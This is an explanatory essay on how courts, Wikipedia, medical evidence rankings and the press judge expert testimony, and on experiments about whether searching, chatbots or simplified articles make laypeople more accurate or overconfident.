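A 2023 amendment added the words "more likely than not" because many judges had been leaving the second and fourth questions to juries. The committee that drafts the rules also wanted to stop experts from claiming more than their methods could support, especially in forensic science. Judicature's *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* reports that Eric Lander, who was helping to lead a government review of forensic science, asked whether the committee could "change a comma" in the rule so that it could attach a long note on forensic evidence. It couldn't, because its notes may only explain real changes to the text.

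Chief Justice Rehnquist complained that *Daubert* would turn judges into "amateur scientists". Judges have advantages over the commenter, including more time and opposing lawyers paid to find the weak points in each expert's evidence. They also have an easier question to answer, which is whether a method is reliable enough for a jury to hear about it. According to the committee's notes, this is a lower standard than being correct.

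### What qualifications secure in court

Under Rule 702, a witness can qualify as an expert through knowledge, skill, experience, training or education, so a degree isn't required. One court allowed an engineer with nearly thirty years at Ford to identify a kidnapper's car from surveillance video. In science, though, *Expertise on Trial* reports no known case outside forensics in which a court accepted an expert without formal credentials.

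Credentials can qualify a scientist to testify as an expert, but the judge must still examine the scientist's methods. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), experts said that industrial chemicals called PCBs had helped cause a man's lung cancer. The Supreme Court reviewed the studies they cited. In one, infant mice had developed a different kind of cancer. Of four studies of people, two found no statistically significant link, one didn't mention PCBs, and the fourth involved people who had also been exposed to other causes of cancer. The Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the experts because only the experts' own word connected the studies to their conclusion.

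Anyone can check whether a study mentions PCBs. But Justice Stevens objected that the majority had assessed the studies one at a time, although the experts had relied on all of them together. Several weak studies can add up to a strong case if they have different weaknesses, and judging whether they do takes some expertise. An amateur who reads the vaccine studies one by one and finds a flaw in each can make the same mistake.

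Judges check whether an expert's field fits the question. One court barred a specialist in blood disorders from testifying about a spinal cord disease. Another rejected an expert on road cycling in a case about mountain biking. When *Expertise on Trial* appeared, no study had tested how well judges tell qualified experts from unqualified ones.

Officially, a credential only helps to get a witness admitted, and jurors may give the testimony whatever weight they choose. In practice, the credential may well add weight. O'Brien et al. (2022), in *Scientific Disciplines and the Admissibility of Expert Evidence in Courts*, note that people judge experts partly by symbols such as their credentials and where they work. Some appeal courts tell judges not to call a witness an "expert" in front of the jury because it sounds like an endorsement.

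### Brewer's coin

If a court admits both sides' experts, the jury has to choose between them. The legal philosopher Scott Brewer argued in 1998 that juries often can't do this rationally. *Expertise on Trial* sets out his argument, which considers four ways a non-expert might choose.

Jurors lack the knowledge to assess the science themselves. They could look for contradictions and bad logic, but only a small share of experts' mistakes are obvious enough for a layperson to notice. They could go by demeanour, meaning how confident or sincere a witness seems, but this has no particular connection with being right. They could compare credentials, but they would have to trust other experts about which credentials matter, and those experts' standing rests on further credentials. Opposing experts are also often about equally well qualified. Brewer concludes that when they are, and both are sincere,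 a non-expert will do no better on average than "by tossing a coin".

Brewer thinks such a verdict is illegitimate even when it happens to be correct. Nobody would accept a jury's finding that a traffic light was red if the jurors had decided it by tossing a coin.

Brewer is especially wary of demeanour. Goldman reports his warning that it is least trustworthy where there is a lucrative market for it. Lawyers will pay well for a witness who persuades juries, so a convincing manner may only show that the witness has the skill lawyers pay for. The same is probably true of people who make a living explaining vaccines on podcasts.

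Brewer's conclusion depends heavily on the experts being evenly matched. *No Need to Toss a Coin*, a later article, argues that no set of criteria can settle every conflict between experts, but criteria may still settle some. A trial can also make experts look more evenly matched than they are. If 970 of 1,000 toxicologists think a drug is safe, the injured person's lawyer needs to find only one of the other 30, and the jury will see one expert on each side. Jurors who knew how the whole field was divided could choose between the two much more reliably than by tossing a coin.

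Brewer's remedy is to have people with both legal authority and scientific training decide scientific cases. *Expertise on Trial* argues that this doesn't solve the problem, because someone trained in the basic tools of science would still be a novice in most of the fields that come to court. Faigman, in *Overcoming Judicial Innumeracy*, instead proposes bringing peer review into the courts, which would give judges help from people who know the subject.

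### Wikipedia's rules on sources

Most of Wikipedia's editors are anonymous, so nobody can easily check whether one of them has a doctorate. Its rules mostly avoid this problem by relying on reliable published sources instead of editors' credentials. Editors may not add original research, which includes combining two published sources to reach a conclusion that neither states. If the commenter found a new argument against the specialists after three hours of reading, she couldn't add it to the vaccine article, even if it was right. A professor of immunology couldn't add her own unpublished argument either.

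Blogs and other self-published work are usually unacceptable as sources unless the author is an established expert on the subject and independent publishers have already published their work in that field. An immunologist's blog might therefore be usable for a point about immunology, but not for one about economics. Editors may not use even an expert's blog as a source about a living person other than the expert.

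Wikipedia editors also keep a list of their past decisions about frequently used sources. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025), a guide for people who study the site's neutrality, explains that editors consider *Forbes* generally reliable when a staff member wrote the article, but not when an outside contributor did. They accept *HuffPost* except on politics.

Wikipedia gives a dissenting view space in proportion to its support in reliable sources, and may give none to a view held by a tiny minority. It will therefore repeat specialists' mistakes until reliable publications correct them. This makes it useful for learning what specialists think, but a poor place to look for evidence that they are wrong.

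The available studies suggest that these rules affect what editors cite, but they don't show how accurate the articles are. *What did Elon change?* (2025) compares Wikipedia with Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's language model. Sources that Wikipedia's editors rate as generally reliable make up 12.7% of Wikipedia's citations and 7.7% of Grokipedia's. Sources they rate as generally unreliable make up 2.9% and 5.4%, respectively. But Wikipedia should do well on ratings its own editors wrote, and about 84% of its citations are to sources in neither group.

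A 2020 study by Nicholson and colleagues used a more independent measure. According to *Research Citations Building Trust in Wikipedia* (2024), the study found that the research Wikipedia cites is more than twice as likely to be supported as the scientific literature in general. That is a good sign, although editors may be citing famous papers, which other scientists are more likely to have tested. The finding also doesn't show that the articles describe the research correctly.

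### How medicine ranks evidence

Many medical guidelines rate the evidence for a treatment by the kind of study it comes from. The Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine published one well-known ranking. In its 2011 version, the levels for whether a treatment helps are roughly these:

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | A systematic review of randomised trials |
| 2 | A single randomised trial, or an observational study that found a dramatic effect |
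| 3 | A study that follows treated and untreated patients without assigning treatment at random |
| 4 | Reports on a series of patients, or comparisons with past patients |
| 5 | Reasoning from how the body or the treatment works |

The previous version had put expert opinion "without explicit critical appraisal" at level 5. The 2011 version leaves it out altogether.

Linus Pauling, for example, based his claims about vitamin C and cancer on a comparison that counts as level 4 evidence, while the Mayo Clinic's randomised trials count as level 2. His Nobel Prizes don't affect the ranking. Someone who knew nothing about cancer could have used the levels to see that the trials were better evidence, but not to judge whether Pauling's objections to them were sound.

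Panels using GRADE, another widely used scheme, rate the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies usually start at low. Panels then lower the rating for problems such as bias or conflicting results, and can raise it for strengths such as a very large effect. Expert opinion isn't a category of evidence in GRADE either, and panels should instead rate the evidence the opinion is based on. If a doctor says the vaccine is safe because none of her 200 vaccinated patients developed the nerve disorder, the panel should rate the evidence from those 200 patients, who are too few to reveal a rare harm.

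Medicine has good reason to be strict about this, because trials have overturned many treatments that experienced doctors recommended. But a low rating is easy to misread. If a harm affects one person in 100,000, a trial that vaccinated 20,000 people would find only 0.2 cases on average. Researchers have to look for it in the records of very large populations, and under GRADE, evidence from those studies usually starts at low certainty. A commenter who sees "low certainty" may think specialists have doubts about the vaccine, when the label mainly reflects the type of study.

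The schemes still depend on experts to judge how serious a bias is, or whether a trial's patients were similar enough to the ones the guideline is for. A specialist's credentials can qualify her for the panel, but her opinion doesn't count as evidence.

### How journalists choose experts

Of these four groups, journalists have the least time to choose sources and the loosest rules for doing so. *How to think about journalism in a world of experts* (Time, 2025), a paper for the Reuters Institute at Oxford by the Norwegian science journalist Jon Kåre Time, cites a study of nine countries in which experts made up 26% of the sources in online news, 19% in print and 10% on television. According to the paper, reporters look for people who are available at short notice, speak clearly and are willing to give a definite opinion. One of the most important factors is whether other journalists have already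 used the same person. So if five newspapers quote the same immunologist, one reporter may have chosen her and the other four copied that choice.

Lack of time also explains why reporters often don't check what experts tell them. A reporter who writes "the vaccine is dangerous" has to defend the claim, but one who quotes an immunologist saying so can leave that to the immunologist. The expert's title therefore gets the source into the story and also takes the place of evidence. Sometimes nobody has checked the title either, and British newspapers have quoted supposed experts who had false credentials or didn't exist.

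Checks on whether a source's expertise fits the question are also weak. A study of two Austrian newspapers during the COVID-19 pandemic found that most of the experts the papers interviewed had published research on the pandemic, but many commented on matters well outside their own area. For example, modellers of the virus's spread talked about vaccination. German reporters seem to have chosen well in the same period, since the scientists they used tended to have high expertise in the crisis. Earlier research had often found little connection between scientists' expertise and how often they appeared in the media.

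News coverage can be especially favorable to dissenters. Reporters who want to be fair may give both sides equal space even when nearly all the experts are on one side, and tobacco companies exploited this habit for years. Reporters can avoid this by saying which view is the consensus, but they first have to find out whether there is one.

The sociologist Harry Collins thinks non-experts can often judge an expert consensus fairly without understanding the science. In 1999 South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, decided that pregnant women with HIV should not receive the drug AZT, and pointed to a large scientific literature on its dangers. Those papers existed, but Collins says anyone who could search a medical database would have seen that most were old and that hardly anyone was still publishing new ones. He is judging with hindsight, and a newcomer might not have known how to interpret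 the decline, but someone could make this kind of check in an evening.

Collins has also argued, with two colleagues, that judges should identify the scientific consensus rather than evaluate the science. That would move courts back towards *Frye*. It would help jurors who see one expert on each side, but it would disadvantage someone harmed by a product before specialists recognised the danger.

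### The same immunologist in four places

These institutions might treat the retired immunologist who blames the vaccine for the nerve disorder very differently.

| | What her credentials do | Who checks that they fit the question | What happens to her dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court | Help to get her admitted, and may also impress jurors | The judge, if the other side objects | The jury hears it if her methods are reliable |
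| Wikipedia | With earlier publications in the field, may make her blog usable | Any editor who takes an interest | It gets space in proportion to its published support, possibly none |
| Medical guideline | May get her onto the panel, but add nothing to the evidence | The panel's organisers; the panel checks whether her evidence fits | The panel rates her evidence, not her opinion |
| Newspaper | Get her quoted, and often take the place of evidence | The reporter, if anyone | It may get as much space as the consensus |

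Courts and encyclopedias treat dissenting experts differently partly because they serve different purposes. A court owes each side a hearing, so a judge may admit testimony from an expert whose methods only "a recognized minority" of scientists use. An encyclopedia's readers mostly want to know what is generally accepted. If the commenter learns that the immunologist testified in a trial, she can infer that the judge let the jury hear the testimony, but not that many scientists agree with it. If Wikipedia doesn't mention the immunologist's theory, the theory probably has little support in reliable sources, though it could still be true.

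## Experiments on whether brief research makes people more accurate

If Wikipedia doesn't mention the immunologist's theory, the commenter will probably search for it online. The earlier calculations assumed that an amateur judges a yes-or-no claim correctly 60% of the time (r = 0.6), but an evening of searching might raise or lower that figure. Researchers can test this by giving people a claim, asking some of them to search, and comparing everyone's verdicts with an answer the researchers already have.

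### Searching for news that is false

*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments run in the United States between late 2019 and late 2021. Participants read an article, usually one of the day's most popular from mainstream or low-quality news sites, and said whether its central claim was true, false or misleading, or impossible to determine. The researchers asked some of them to search online before answering. Professional fact-checkers, usually five or six, rated the same articles, and their most common verdict counted as the right answer.

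The first experiment recruited 3,006 people. Those who weren't asked to search rated false or misleading articles as true about 30% of the time, compared with about 36% for those who were, a relative increase of 19%. The other four experiments found similar or larger increases. The last two columns of the table show how many percentage points searching added to the share of "true" ratings.

| Experiment | Who was compared | When they read the articles | False articles | True articles |
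|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searchers and non-searchers | Within 48 hours of publication | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2 | The same people before and after searching | Within 48 hours | +7.1 | +2.1 |
| 3 | As in 2, with new people and the same articles | At least three months later | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4 | As in 2, with articles about COVID-19 | Within 72 hours | +6.7 | +3.0 |
| 5 | Searchers and non-searchers, with browser data | Within 72 hours | +10.7 | +15 |

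The increases for true articles in experiments 2 and 4 were small enough to be due to chance. In experiment 2, 17.6% of the people who had correctly called an article false changed their answer to "true" after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed to "false".

The fact-checkers often disagreed with each other, scoring 0.42 for agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Aslett and colleagues repeated the analysis without the articles whose verdict could have changed if one fact-checker had voted differently. Searching still increased belief in the remaining false articles, but the increase was no longer statistically significant in two of the four studies they rechecked this way. The result is therefore less secure than five matching experiments would suggest.

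It also doesn't show that searching made people less accurate overall, because they believed more true articles too. In one set of 155 articles, the fact-checkers rated 102 true and 37 false or misleading, and couldn't settle the other 16. If a reader judged 100 articles with that balance of true and false, the changes in experiment 1 would lead her to accept about five more true articles and one or two more false ones, making her more accurate overall. But someone who searches only when a story already looks doubtful will be checking a much higher share of false ones, and searching may make her less accurate.

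Searching seems mainly to have made people more willing to believe what they had read. Suppose that without searching, a reader accepts 60% of true articles and 30% of false ones, so she is twice as likely to accept an article if it is true. With the changes from experiment 1, she accepts about 67% of true articles and 36% of false ones, and the ratio falls to about 1.9. Her rejections become slightly more informative, because she goes from being 1.75 times as likely to reject an article if it is false to almost twice as likely.

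None of these experiments tested whether people can judge a scientific consensus. The articles were news stories, many only a day or two old, and no body of specialists had reached a view on most of them. The commenter's search about the vaccine resembles the experiments if she starts from a popular article that spreads the rumour, but much less if she starts by asking what the specialists think.

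### Data voids

In the fifth experiment, people installed a browser extension that recorded their Google searches and the top ten results. The researchers rated the sites with scores from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists assess how reliable news sites are. When people searched about a false article, 38% of them saw at least one unreliable site, compared with 15% when they searched about a true one.

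A data void is a topic or search phrase on which reliable sources have published little or nothing, so a search returns mostly unreliable pages. Low-quality sites help create data voids by copying one another's stories, which makes a single false report look like several. They also coin phrases that other publishers don't use and encourage readers to search for them. Data voids also arise because reliable outlets may ignore a false story, and most false stories never get a fact-check.

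One article in the experiment claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine" because of lockdowns and vaccine mandates. Of the searches that used the phrase "engineered famine", 63% returned an unreliable site, compared with none of those that used "famine" without "engineered". People who repeated the article's wording were far more likely to find other sites that agreed with it.

About 9% of all searches copied the article's headline or web address. For false articles, 77% of these searches returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. Some of the difference arose because the search found the original article again, but without that article the figures were still 57% and 18%. People with weaker digital skills were more likely to search this way.

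Searching increased belief in false articles among people who saw lower-quality results. People whose results came only from very reliable news sites were about as likely to believe a false article as people who hadn't searched, so even good results didn't help. This pattern fits the explanation that bad results mislead people, but it doesn't prove it. People chose their own search terms, so those who got bad results may have differed in other ways from those who got good ones.

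The commenter's search terms may therefore matter as much as the time she spends. If the rumour has its own name for the nerve disorder, searching for that name may lead mostly to people who believe the rumour. Searching for the vaccine's name and "safety" is more likely to lead to a health agency.

### Experiments in which searching helped

Kobayashi, Taka and Suzuki (2021), in *Can “Googling” correct misbelief?*, found the opposite effect in Japan. They used the false claim that Zainichi Koreans, long-term residents of Korean descent, make up more than 20% of people on welfare, when the true figure was about 1.7%. In the first of two experiments, 510 people spent five to ten minutes searching for information, half on the welfare claim and half on an unrelated claim about online shopping. Afterwards, 26% of those who had researched the welfare claim believed it, compared with 38% of those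 who had researched the shopping claim.

The improvement came from people who disliked South Korea, although the researchers had expected people to look for pages that confirmed their prejudices. The researchers estimated that about 50% of this group believed the claim without researching it and 26% believed it after doing so. In a second experiment, with 2,189 people, researching the claim also reduced belief in it, by 7 percentage points with the original instructions and by 15 points when the researchers told people to look for information that was as agreeable as possible. In both experiments, though, people who researched the claim ended up feeling slightly colder towards Koreans, probably because they came across many hostile pages during their search.

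Kessler and Humprecht (2023), in *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, showed 105 people in a Zurich laboratory one of three misleading videos about COVID-19 vaccines. They then asked each person to research the video's content online for as long as they liked, which took 17 minutes on average. On a five-point scale, people's average rating of the content's credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9, and their rating of the speaker's fell from 2.3 to 1.9. Everyone searched, so some of the fall might have happened anyway once people had time to think. 87% of the participants were already vaccinated, and most didn't find the videos very credible to begin with.

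In *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (2021), Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues paid Americans to rate how misleading articles were, and required some of them to search for evidence first. Searching brought the ratings closer to those of professional journalists. This is the most surprising contrast with the Aslett team's results, because nearly half of the 368 articles came from a project by members of that team. The average rating of 16 or more searchers predicted another journalist's rating better than the average of three journalists did.

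The result was better partly because averaging many people's ratings cancels out some individual mistakes. Another reason is that the searching task put more people off. The researchers had to assign 2,185 people to it to get 622 who qualified, compared with 1,530 for the task without searching. Those who stayed may have been more careful.

The two findings are also compatible. In Aslett's first experiment, searching increased belief in true articles from low-quality sites by 10.5 points and belief in false articles by 5.7. A reader could therefore believe more false articles after searching and still be better at telling which articles on a low-quality site were true.

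### Why the results differ

The most likely explanation is what people found when they searched. The Japanese claim was about a single number, and official statistics showed that it was wrong. It had circulated widely, so others had already written about it. Most people in that experiment said the most useful page they found was neutral and factual. Those who preferred a page hostile to Koreans were more likely to start believing the claim than to stop. In Zurich, more than 40% of the searches that mentioned vaccination had a negative slant, but only about 8% of the pages people read contained completely false claims. The results of all three studies fit the idea that people tend to believe what the search engine shows them.

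The effect of searching probably depends on whether a reliable source has addressed the particular claim. Coverage of the general subject isn't enough. Reliable outlets covered COVID-19 heavily in June 2020, when Aslett's fourth experiment took place, and searching still increased belief in false articles. Waiting three months didn't help either. By the time of the Zurich study in November 2021, however, fact-checkers and health agencies had been answering claims about the vaccines for about a year.

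The kind of claim may also matter. A misleading article often combines true details with a false conclusion. Someone who looks up the "engineered famine" will find that lockdowns happened and food prices rose, and may take this as support for the whole story. The welfare claim had no such true details.

The studies also used different people and measured different things. Aslett's participants were Americans answering online surveys, while Kessler and Humprecht watched a small group of Swiss residents in a laboratory, where people may search more carefully than they do at home. None of these experiments varied the topic, the people and the search results one at a time, so this explanation is still partly a guess. If it is right, searching should help with a question like the commenter's, because health agencies usually publish answers to well-known vaccine rumours, but it should help much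 less in the first days of a new rumour.

### How close a search brings people to experts

Unlike news stories, medical cases have experts in the usual sense. Levine and Mehrotra (2021), in *Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians*, gave 5,000 American adults a short description of an illness and asked them to imagine that a close relative had it. They listed up to three possible diagnoses and said how urgently the relative needed care. They then searched the internet for an average of 12 minutes and answered again.

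Before searching, 49.8% of participants included the right diagnosis among their answers, and afterwards 54.0% did. Primary care doctors, who didn't search, scored 95.7%, so 12 minutes of searching closed about a tenth of the gap. Participants judged how urgent the case was correctly about 74% of the time both before and after searching. Most kept their original diagnosis, while about 10% changed from a wrong one to a right one and 5% from right to wrong.

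Searching can help much more with easier cases. *Patients’ Use of the Internet to Find Reliable Medical Information* describes an experiment on minor ailments. Among 155 people who didn't recognise the condition at first, 11% guessed it correctly before searching and 44% were right afterwards. They had more room to improve, and common complaints are easy to look up. Of another 34 people who thought they recognised the condition and didn't search, only nine were right.

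GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions published by David Rein and colleagues in 2023, shows how little searching can help with hard questions. People who had or were pursuing doctorates in biology, physics or chemistry wrote questions that they hoped nobody could answer just by searching the web. Other experts in the same field answered about 65% correctly. Skilled non-experts, who had similar training in a different field, answered 34% correctly, although they spent an average of more than half an hour on each question and could use any website except AI assistants.

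Each question had four options, so guessing alone would give 25%. If people either knew an answer or guessed at random, the non-experts knew about 12% of the answers and the experts about 53%. The question writers earned bonuses when non-experts failed, so these scores don't measure how well searching works on a typical specialist question. Still, they show that intelligent people with doctorates in other subjects can spend half an hour online and do little better than guessing. The experts' score of 65% also shows that a single specialist can often be wrong on a difficult question, which is one reason to care about consensus.

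AI models have since exceeded both human scores. A non-expert who could ask one would probably do much better on these questions than the people in the study, though the expertise would come from the model.

### Lateral reading

More education doesn't always make people better at judging what they find online. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew, education researchers at Stanford, watched 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians with doctorates and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate websites. The historians and students tended to stay on a site and read it closely, and official-looking logos and web addresses often misled them. The fact-checkers left the site almost at once to see what others said about it, and they reached sounder conclusions in much less time.

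The fact-checkers' method is called lateral reading because it means reading across several browser tabs instead of down one page. A lateral reader who lands on an unfamiliar site first finds out who runs it by searching for the name of the organisation or author, and she looks through the results before opening one. She checks whether someone has already investigated the claim, and traces it to its original source if she can. She decides whether the site is worth reading only after these checks.

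An older approach teaches students to examine the page itself. *Improving college students’ fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* gives the example of the CRAAP test, a long list of questions about a page's currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose. A reader who answers these from the page alone relies on what its owner chose to put there. A campaign group that gives itself a scientific name and lists its references neatly can do well on most of the questions.

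People can learn lateral reading fairly quickly. Resnick and colleagues describe a study in which students searched and reasoned better after two 75-minute lessons. In the college civics course, students taught the method were more likely to use it, and to judge a source's trustworthiness correctly, than students who took the course without it. These students were tested soon after the teaching, on tasks much like those they had practised, so the results don't show how many would still check a website a year later.

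*Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science* reports experiments in which non-experts judged science posts on a simulated social media site. Some saw a pop-up advising them to use fact-checkers' techniques, and some earned money for accurate answers. The pop-up helped mainly when participants knew little about the source. Payment made people more accurate even on technical material, which suggests that some errors that seem to come from a lack of ability may come from a lack of effort.

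Lateral reading is a second-order assessment, because readers use it to judge whom to trust. If the commenter had used it on the confident blog post, she might have learned within minutes that its author sells an alternative to the vaccine. Data voids would also have been less of a problem, since she would have searched for the author's name instead of the author's phrases. But she couldn't use it to find out whether a retired immunologist with a good reputation had read the studies correctly.

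### Researching with a chatbot

Many people now ask a chatbot instead of reading search results. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues describe a randomised trial of chatbot use with 1,298 people in Britain. Each person read medical scenarios and had to name a relevant condition and decide what kind of care to seek. Some used one of three chatbots, while the others used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

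The models identified a relevant condition about 95% of the time when researchers gave them the scenarios directly. People using the same models did so less than 35% of the time, no better than people using their usual methods. The people using the models often left out important details when describing the symptoms, and they didn't always pick the right answer from the chatbot's suggestions. Newer models may do more to draw out the missing details, but a model's test score still doesn't measure how accurate its users are.

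Chatbots can change people's minds. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,193 Americans who each described a conspiracy theory they believed. An AI model then argued against it. In the second experiment, people's average confidence in their theory fell from about 80 to 66 on a 100-point scale, compared with a drop of only about 1 point among people who talked to the AI about something unrelated.

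To find out why, the researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time. The effect didn't clearly change when the AI kept its answers short, when it informed people without trying to persuade them, or when people knew in advance that it would try to change their minds. A single message had about 79% of the effect of a whole conversation. But when the researchers told the AI not to use facts or reasoned arguments, confidence fell by only about 4 points instead of 11. People who distrusted AI still changed their minds a good deal, though somewhat less than others. The experiments could detect only large differences, so some of the other features may matter a little.

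These results suggest that many people who believe conspiracy theories respond to good evidence when someone shows it to them. But the AI always argued against the theory, and Costello and colleagues measured how far people moved towards the AI's position. That movement makes people more accurate only if the theory is false, as most popular conspiracy theories are.

An ordinary chatbot may not argue against a conspiracy theory at all. In *Just Asking Questions*, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025) asked several leading chatbots about nine conspiracy theories in November 2024, posing as someone casually curious. Some questions assumed the theory was true, such as why the CIA killed President Kennedy. The answers varied widely between chatbots and between theories. Companies have since replaced those models, so the details are out of date, but what a person finds can still depend on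 which chatbot they choose and how they phrase the question.

For *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues asked 304 Americans to judge statements before and after reading an AI's response. People changed their views most when the response was detailed and moderately confident. Companies could use this finding to make chatbots more persuasive, but it doesn't help readers decide when to believe them. The paper also cites research by Valdemar Danry and others in which misleading AI explanations were more persuasive than accurate ones.

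Non-experts have particular trouble telling good explanations from bad ones. In *The Impact of AI Generated Content on Decision Making*, Li, Chen and Demartini (2026) gave 30 university students short texts about public issues, some written by people and some by AI. Half of the students were studying chemical or environmental engineering, and half of the issues involved chemistry, such as the dangers of long-lasting industrial chemicals. On the chemistry issues, students without that background found the reasoning hard to follow, so they relied on the texts' conclusions and tended to keep their first opinion. The engineering students could check some of the claims against what they knew. The study was small, and it measured changes of opinion rather than accuracy, since some questions were about what governments should ban.

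A reader can score higher by relying on a chatbot without getting any better at judging the questions herself. Suppose the chatbot answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and she would get 60 right on her own. If she accepts all its answers, her score rises to 90, but she gets all ten of the questions it missed wrong. If her errors are independent of the chatbot's, she would have answered about six of those ten correctly by herself.

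Researchers can separate the two by including questions that the tool gets wrong and comparing how often people accept its right and wrong answers. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes a similar test, in which 46 doctors each made 16 decisions about skin conditions with help from an AI model. They didn't know beforehand that some of its answers or citations were wrong. The doctors were more accurate overall with the model's help, but they also relied on it when they shouldn't have, and a layperson is even less likely to notice such mistakes.

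If the commenter asks a good chatbot about the vaccine, she will probably learn what the specialists think, and she will probably end up with a true belief. But she will have deferred to the specialists through the chatbot rather than checking the studies herself.

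## Experiments and surveys on confidence and trust

If the commenter gets the specialists' conclusion from a chatbot, she may feel that she has understood the vaccine studies herself. This doesn't make her answer worse, but she may then feel qualified to overrule the specialists on the next medical question she reads about. Researchers therefore need to measure how sure people are as well as how often they are right. Someone who judges 60 out of 100 claims correctly but thinks she got 80 right is overconfident, even if reading has made her more accurate than before.

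### Beginners' theories

Sanchez and Dunning (2018), in *Overconfidence among beginners*, found that people became overconfident as they learned an unfamiliar task. In four of their six studies, participants did tasks such as diagnosing invented "zombie diseases" from patients' symptoms. No symptom was a sure sign of a disease, so participants had to learn case by case which symptoms made each disease more likely.

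The participants weren't overconfident at the start. After just a few patients their confidence rose sharply, while their accuracy improved only slowly. Later patients didn't fit some of their ideas, and their confidence levelled off for a while before it began to rise again. Sanchez and Dunning reported in a summary for *Harvard Business Review* the same year that participants at first thought they were right about 50% of the time and were right 55% of the time. Soon they put their accuracy at 73%, when it had not yet reached 60%.

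Sanchez and Dunning traced the surge to theories that people formed after very few cases. Such theories can easily arise by chance. Suppose there are eight symptoms, and each occurs in half of all patients, ill or not, so none of them helps with diagnosis. If a beginner sees three ill patients, there is about a 66% chance that all three share at least one symptom. The beginner will probably notice the shared symptom and think it is a sign of the illness.

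These participants found out whether each diagnosis was correct, and those corrections slowed the rise in their confidence. The commenter won't soon find out whether she read the vaccine trials correctly, so her first theory may last for years. But she can ask specialists, which the participants diagnosing zombies could not do.

Overconfidence of this size would not by itself lead her to reject a consensus that is right 95% of the time, since 73% is still well below 95%. But it does make her take her doubts too seriously. If she disagrees with the specialists and believes she is 73% accurate, she will estimate about a 12% chance that they are wrong. At her real accuracy of 60%, the chance is about 7%. To reject the consensus outright, she must either overrate herself far more than the participants did or underrate the specialists.

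### Searching, and reading simple articles

Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015), in *Searching for Explanations*, tested whether using the internet makes people think they know more. They asked some participants to search online for answers to questions such as how a zipper works, and others to answer without searching. Everyone then rated how well they could explain unrelated subjects, such as the weather. The searchers rated themselves higher, even when the researchers had arranged for the search to turn up nothing useful. Fisher and colleagues concluded that people mistake having access to information for knowing it.

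Eliseev and Marsh (2023) also found in experiments that people who searched for an explanation rated their own ability higher than people who read the same explanation without searching. People who only saw a list of search results before reading were as confident as those who had searched, so familiarity may explain part of the effect. Both teams asked people how well they could explain something, not whether they would overrule an expert.

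Lisa Scharrer and colleagues at the University of Münster came closer to that question. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, they gave 73 Germans four stories in which an imaginary friend with a health problem wanted to know whether a claim was true, such as that eating chillies lowers blood pressure. After each story, participants read a real article about relevant research, reproduced word for word. Some articles were written for the general public and others for experts.

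After reading the popular articles, people agreed more with the claims. Times Higher Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy* reports that they also trusted their own judgement more and felt less need to ask someone who knew more. Scharrer and colleagues suggest that a simplified account gives readers the impression that little has been left out.

This complicates Levy's advice that laypeople should read sources written for them. An encyclopedia article may be the best way to learn what specialists think, but it may also make the reader feel that she no longer needs them. That does little harm if she accepts what the article reports, because she is still deferring to the specialists. It does more harm if she mistakes the article's simple summary for the evidence itself and starts to argue from it.

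Using real articles makes the experiment lifelike but harder to interpret, because articles for experts differ from popular ones in vocabulary and usually also in how much they include about methods and limits. *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science* describes a larger survey, in which 1,192 people read a text with more or less jargon. Those who read the plainer versions were not unduly sure of their own judgement, and they rated the author's honesty and goodwill more highly. This makes it hard to blame simple language alone for readers' overconfidence. If both results are right, plain words may be harmless, and the overconfidence may come from leaving out the complications.

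Cruz and Lombrozo, in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, ran nine experiments with 6,698 participants and found that jargon can make an explanation more satisfying even though people understand it less. The confident blog post against the vaccine could therefore persuade the commenter by using terms she doesn't understand.

### Confidence among people who reject a consensus

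Surveys have found that many of the strongest opponents of a scientific consensus think they understand the science well. *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least*, by Fernbach, Light and colleagues, compared opposition to genetically modified foods with knowledge of science and genetics in a representative sample of American adults. The more extreme people's opposition was, the lower they scored on the knowledge questions and the better they thought they understood these foods.

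Light and colleagues (2022) extended this work in *Knowledge overconfidence is associated with anti-consensus views on controversial scientific issues*. They covered seven subjects, including vaccination, evolution, nuclear power and homeopathy, and later added COVID-19 vaccines and masks. Overall, the people most opposed to the consensus knew the least but rated their own knowledge highest, though the pattern was weaker on politically divisive subjects. In one study, participants could bet money on how well they would do on a knowledge test, and opponents of the consensus tended to lose money. This suggests that they believed their own ratings and weren't just exaggerating to the researchers.

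Supporters of science, like its opponents, can be confident in their understanding. As its title indicates, *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding* reports high confidence among people with strong attitudes, who can include strong supporters. Some of these supporters presumably claim to have checked evidence that they have really taken on trust. *Examining the Gap between Science and Public Opinion about Genetically Modified Food* describes a survey in which people who felt they knew more were more likely to agree with scientists about both the safety of genetically modified food and human-caused warming.

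These results can fit together if confidence is highest at both ends. A survey with many strong supporters will then find that confident people tend to accept the consensus, while one with many strong opponents may find the reverse. The same survey also found that people who actually knew more about genetically modified food were more likely to think it safe, but that people who knew more about global warming were less likely to think humans caused it. Its results were more consistent for how much people felt they knew than for how much they actually knew.

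The surveys measured what people knew and what they thought they knew, not how much they had read, so they do not show that reading a little turns people against experts. Even a link between reading and opposition to experts could exist without reading having changed anyone's mind.

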